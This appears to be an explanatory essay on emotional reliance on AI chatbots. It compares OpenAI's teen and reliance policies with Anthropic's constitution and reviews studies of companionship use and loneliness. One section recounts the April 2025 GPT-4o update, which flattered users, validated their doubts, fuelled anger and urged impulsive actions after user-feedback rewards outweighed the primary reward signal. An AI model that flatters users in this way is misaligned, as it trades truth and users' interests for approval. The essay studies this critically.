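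In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for 13- to 17-year-old users to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. The model should put a teenager's safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, said that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human interactions, which it called critical for social, psychological and even biological development. It also wanted trusted adults to supervise and discuss young people's use of these tools.

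According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need more support, the model should encourage them to turn to parents, caregivers, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people. It matters that the list goes beyond parents, because parents are the source of some teenagers' problems.

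OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the model should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the model shouldn't call itself a friend either. An adult with romantic feelings for the model gets a conditional "it is okay", but with teenagers OpenAI tries to keep the model from sounding like a possible partner at all.

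The product may work against these rules. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates products for children, pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers can change the settings to make the chatbot friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. They argued that a warm voice can resonate emotionally with a teenager whatever the model says about its own feelings. Their worry was well founded, but they had not yet tested the new version.

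The stricter rules also depend on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages and apply the teenage version when in doubt. Some adults will therefore lose some freedom under rules meant for minors until they verify their age. Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI's choice to err towards the teenage version makes sense if wrongly restricting an adult does less harm than leaving a child unprotected.

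### Anthropic's approach

On 21 January 2026, six days after Vallone announced that she had joined Anthropic, the company published its own document on how its chatbot should behave. The document lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and does not name Vallone, and nothing connects her with its position on reliance.

OpenAI wrote a root rule, but Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly preferred to cultivate judgement when they wrote *Claude's Constitution*. They want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, and also to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". They give the example of training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might then learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself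 than about the person in front of it. They worry that this trait would spread to other behaviour, in which case a clumsy rule about referrals could do harm in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

Askell and colleagues judge reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and relying on Claude for that is fine. Emotional support requires more care. Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

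This test differs from OpenAI's, which depends on what the person loses through the attachment. A retired man who has thought hard about it and prefers Claude's conversation to his neighbours' would pass Anthropic's test, but might fail OpenAI's if he has stopped seeing the neighbours. Anthropic's test gives more weight to his own judgement. It is also easier to misapply, because isolation can change what a person would endorse, and Claude has to guess what they would conclude after reflection that may never have happened. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. An outsider can at least check a reply against OpenAI's ban on exclusive language.

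Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was blunter in an October 2026 interview for a health conference. *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she called AI romantic partners "a terrible use of AI" and said people should not have them. She also said that Claude "can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner". She feared that AI partners would push people further apart, as she thinks social media has done, and wanted AI to take over repetitive tasks so that people have more time for each other.

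Her remarks are less permissive about the retired man than the constitution is. They are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's approved answer to the user in love, under which the feelings are fine as long as the rest of that person's life is intact. But she was giving her opinion of what people should do, and Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude. A user who relies on Claude for comfort should therefore expect it to follow the constitution's more permissive approach.

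## How is reliance connected to flattery and to companionship?

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from escalating closeness with users, but training that rewards whatever users like can push models to do so. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post of 2 May, lists "emotional over-reliance" among the safety concerns the flattery raised. Vallone used the same phrase in her LinkedIn post later that year.

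### The April 2025 update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. According to OpenAI, the April model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

During post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

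Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to quit a job to sell candles. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal carries 90 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If it carries 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes flattery more common even though nobody at the company asked for it.

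Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the flattery.

Before the rollout, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but its offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the deployment process. The company sided with the users over the testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

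OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. This diagnosis also matters for reliance, because a thumbs-up records how an answer felt when it arrived. The reward doesn't reflect whether the candle seller regretted quitting, or whether a lonely user who enjoyed the conversation cancelled dinner to continue it.

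### How flattery can feed reliance

Sycophancy is a property of responses, so a reader who knows the facts can often spot it in one answer, whereas reliance is a pattern in a person's life. A man who takes every decision to a chatbot, and no longer discusses any of them with his wife, depends on it even though it never flatters him. An accountant whose chatbot praises all her questions may dismiss the praise, finish her work and go home to her family. Removing sycophancy would therefore leave some reliance in place, and a model's sycophancy score is a poor guide to how many people depend on it.

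Flattery can still lead to reliance. Friends get tired, ask awkward questions and have problems of their own, so talking to them may seem like hard work after weeks of easy agreement from a chatbot.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in five experiments with 3,075 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They prompted one version of GPT-4o to support the user's views and another to stay neutral and offer several perspectives. Both had the same instructions on tone and style. A second pass removed validating language from the neutral version, which may also have made it seem a little colder.

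In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions, then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The d values give the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

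In the longest experiment, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to hold 12 conversations with it about personal matters. At the end, the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group also reported lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

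However, they did not spend less time with other people, so the trial does not show that flattery leads to reliance as OpenAI defines it. Ibrahim and colleagues had also registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure and picked topics on which agreement would often be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The result is good evidence that flattery makes human company slightly less satisfying. It would take a much longer trial to find out whether people later withdraw from human company, or get used to the chatbot and stop comparing the two.

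The effects were no stronger among participants with weaker social ties, so a company can't find all the susceptible users by looking only for isolated people.

In the last experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions and chose which one to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A reward signal trained on such choices would favour flattery, much as OpenAI's seems to have done in April 2025.

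### GPT-4o's replacement, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and cut off access to earlier models. One user told The Guardian that the change was "like somebody just moved all of the furniture in your house". GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. According to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, many people thought it more professional and capable, while others found it mechanical and condescending.

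Thousands of users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes an analysis of 1,482 #Keep4o posts by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who found that users grieved for the model much as people grieve for a dead friend. Lai studied people who had joined a protest, so we can't tell from the analysis how common such grief was among ChatGPT's users, some of whom may have missed the old model because it wrote better stories.

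OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026. It gave advance notice this time, but many users still experienced the change as abrupt, according to *Abrupt Termination*, an essay by a clinician. Thousands signed a petition to restore the model. Many of them wanted the warmth that GPT-5 had toned down, but the signers were not asking for the flattering April version, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before.

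The protests showed the commercial cost of a cooler model, and two months later Turley set the growth target for daily users that the New York Times reported. Even if OpenAI does not measure success by time spent, as it says, its choice of models can still strongly favour attachment. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its small-scale tests of new models looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". A model that people grow fond of will tend to do well on all of these. In April, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its own testers' doubts. A policy on reliance could be overruled in the same way whenever the model that follows it best is less popular than the alternative.

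But OpenAI did not always put commercial interests first. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026 against the wishes of its most attached users, although keeping an old model running also costs money. Its decision to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025 does not prove that it put growth first, either. Suddenly removing a model can hurt people who are attached to it, so restoring it may be the kinder choice, even for a company that wishes they had never become so attached.

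*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of this kind of harm by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his team. They analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, Replika's removal of erotic role-play and the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

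The timing leaves little doubt that the updates caused the surge. It is harder to say how many users grieved, because unhappy people have more reason to post and Reddit attracts heavy users. The team also classified only words, so it couldn't tell whether anyone became clinically depressed. The earlier *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) suggests why the loss felt personal. Replika's users came to think that their companion no longer had the same identity, and this perception predicted mourning.

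De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can bring a sense of security and support, and he does not regard it as a problem in itself. But he thinks it makes the user dangerously vulnerable to whatever the company does next. Grief after the update is also weak evidence of what the relationship was like before it, because people mourn good relationships as well as bad ones.

### Does companionship use make people worse off?

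Companionship use means using a chatbot as a friend, confidant or partner, whether or not it was built for that. It can occur without reliance. For example, someone may banter every evening with a chatbot playing a pirate and be no worse off.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and obtained chat histories from 237 of them. Only 11.8 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 percent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Asking people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss much of the use that involves companionship.

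People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (β = −0.48, the estimated difference on the study's scale after adjusting for intensity of use and traits such as age). The association was also negative when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions or their chats. More intense use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the amount of use was a poor indicator of who was struggling.

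The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether the unhappiness or the chatbot use came first. Unhappy people may look to chatbots for company, and the study offers some support for this. Participants with fewer close contacts were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. When the researchers controlled for the size of people's social networks instead of how intensely they used chatbots, the association shrank from −0.48 to −0.22 and was barely statistically significant. The measure of well-being also included loneliness and social support, on which people with few friends are likely to score badly whether or not they use a chatbot.

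*Nature Human Behaviour* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026). That article's headline claim is that AI companions deepen the loneliness they soothe, but a single survey cannot establish this. Zhang and colleagues found that companionship did not appear to make up for a lack of friends, which is a weaker but better supported claim.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. In the observational study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. They compared a random sample of voice mode users with the heaviest users of that mode. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, which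 fits the low prevalence of heightened attachment that OpenAI estimated later that year. Very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence, but even among the heaviest users, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

The other was a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but this is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't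 show how they would have fared without one.

Phang and colleagues report that voice users in the trial did better once the analysis controlled for how long they spent with ChatGPT. This result needs some caution because the type of chatbot may have affected how long people used it, and adjusting for something the treatment can change undoes part of the benefit of randomising.

Following people for longer helps to establish the order of events. 404 Media describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. Increases in chatbot use predicted slightly more emotional isolation later, and isolation predicted chatbot use about as strongly. Dunigan Folk, one of its authors, warned against calling this a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be causing both. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users at two points in time, links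 sustained companionship to lower well-being through less human interaction. The same objection applies here, since a bereavement, for instance, could lead someone to keep using a companion chatbot, see fewer people and feel worse.

Experiments can rule this out, but their results conflict on whether chatbots relieve loneliness. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that De Freitas and other colleagues found AI companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week. But UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Both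 findings could be right, since a pleasant chat can lift someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely after two weeks. The students also had hundreds of possible friends nearby, unlike many lonely people.

The most direct evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from an experiment on people who mostly didn't use them for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them (84.4 percent) used AI most often for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a day (β = −0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

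Participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. They also knew they were giving up AI and reported their own loneliness, so expectations may explain some of the effect. If the effect is real, a policy on emotional reliance would do little about it, because a model that never flirts or calls itself a friend can still remove the reason to ask a neighbour how to fix a tap.

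### Attachment, addiction or something milder

Much of this research uses clinical words loosely. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review team, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, concluded that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

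To count as attached under attachment theory, a person must want to stay near the attachment figure, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. The grief after an update is evidence of suffering at separation, and people who confide in a chatbot when upset may be turning to it in distress, but neither shows that a chatbot gives anyone the confidence to explore. Addiction requires losing control over the habit or continuing it despite conflict and real harm, so liking to be comforted by ChatGPT is not enough on its own.

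According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some questionnaires that measure "AI dependence" may mix emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who panics during an outage because of a deadline could then score as dependent, just like someone who has lost a confidant.

The review also has weaknesses. Its authors lost the records of their original database search and had to verify the included studies afterwards, and they do not claim that the 12 studies are exhaustive. The review stops at 2025, so it does not include the later trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. It concludes that the studies have not demonstrated attachment or addiction, which leaves open whether better studies would.

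OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance is based on what a person has lost, whether or not a psychologist would call them attached or addicted.
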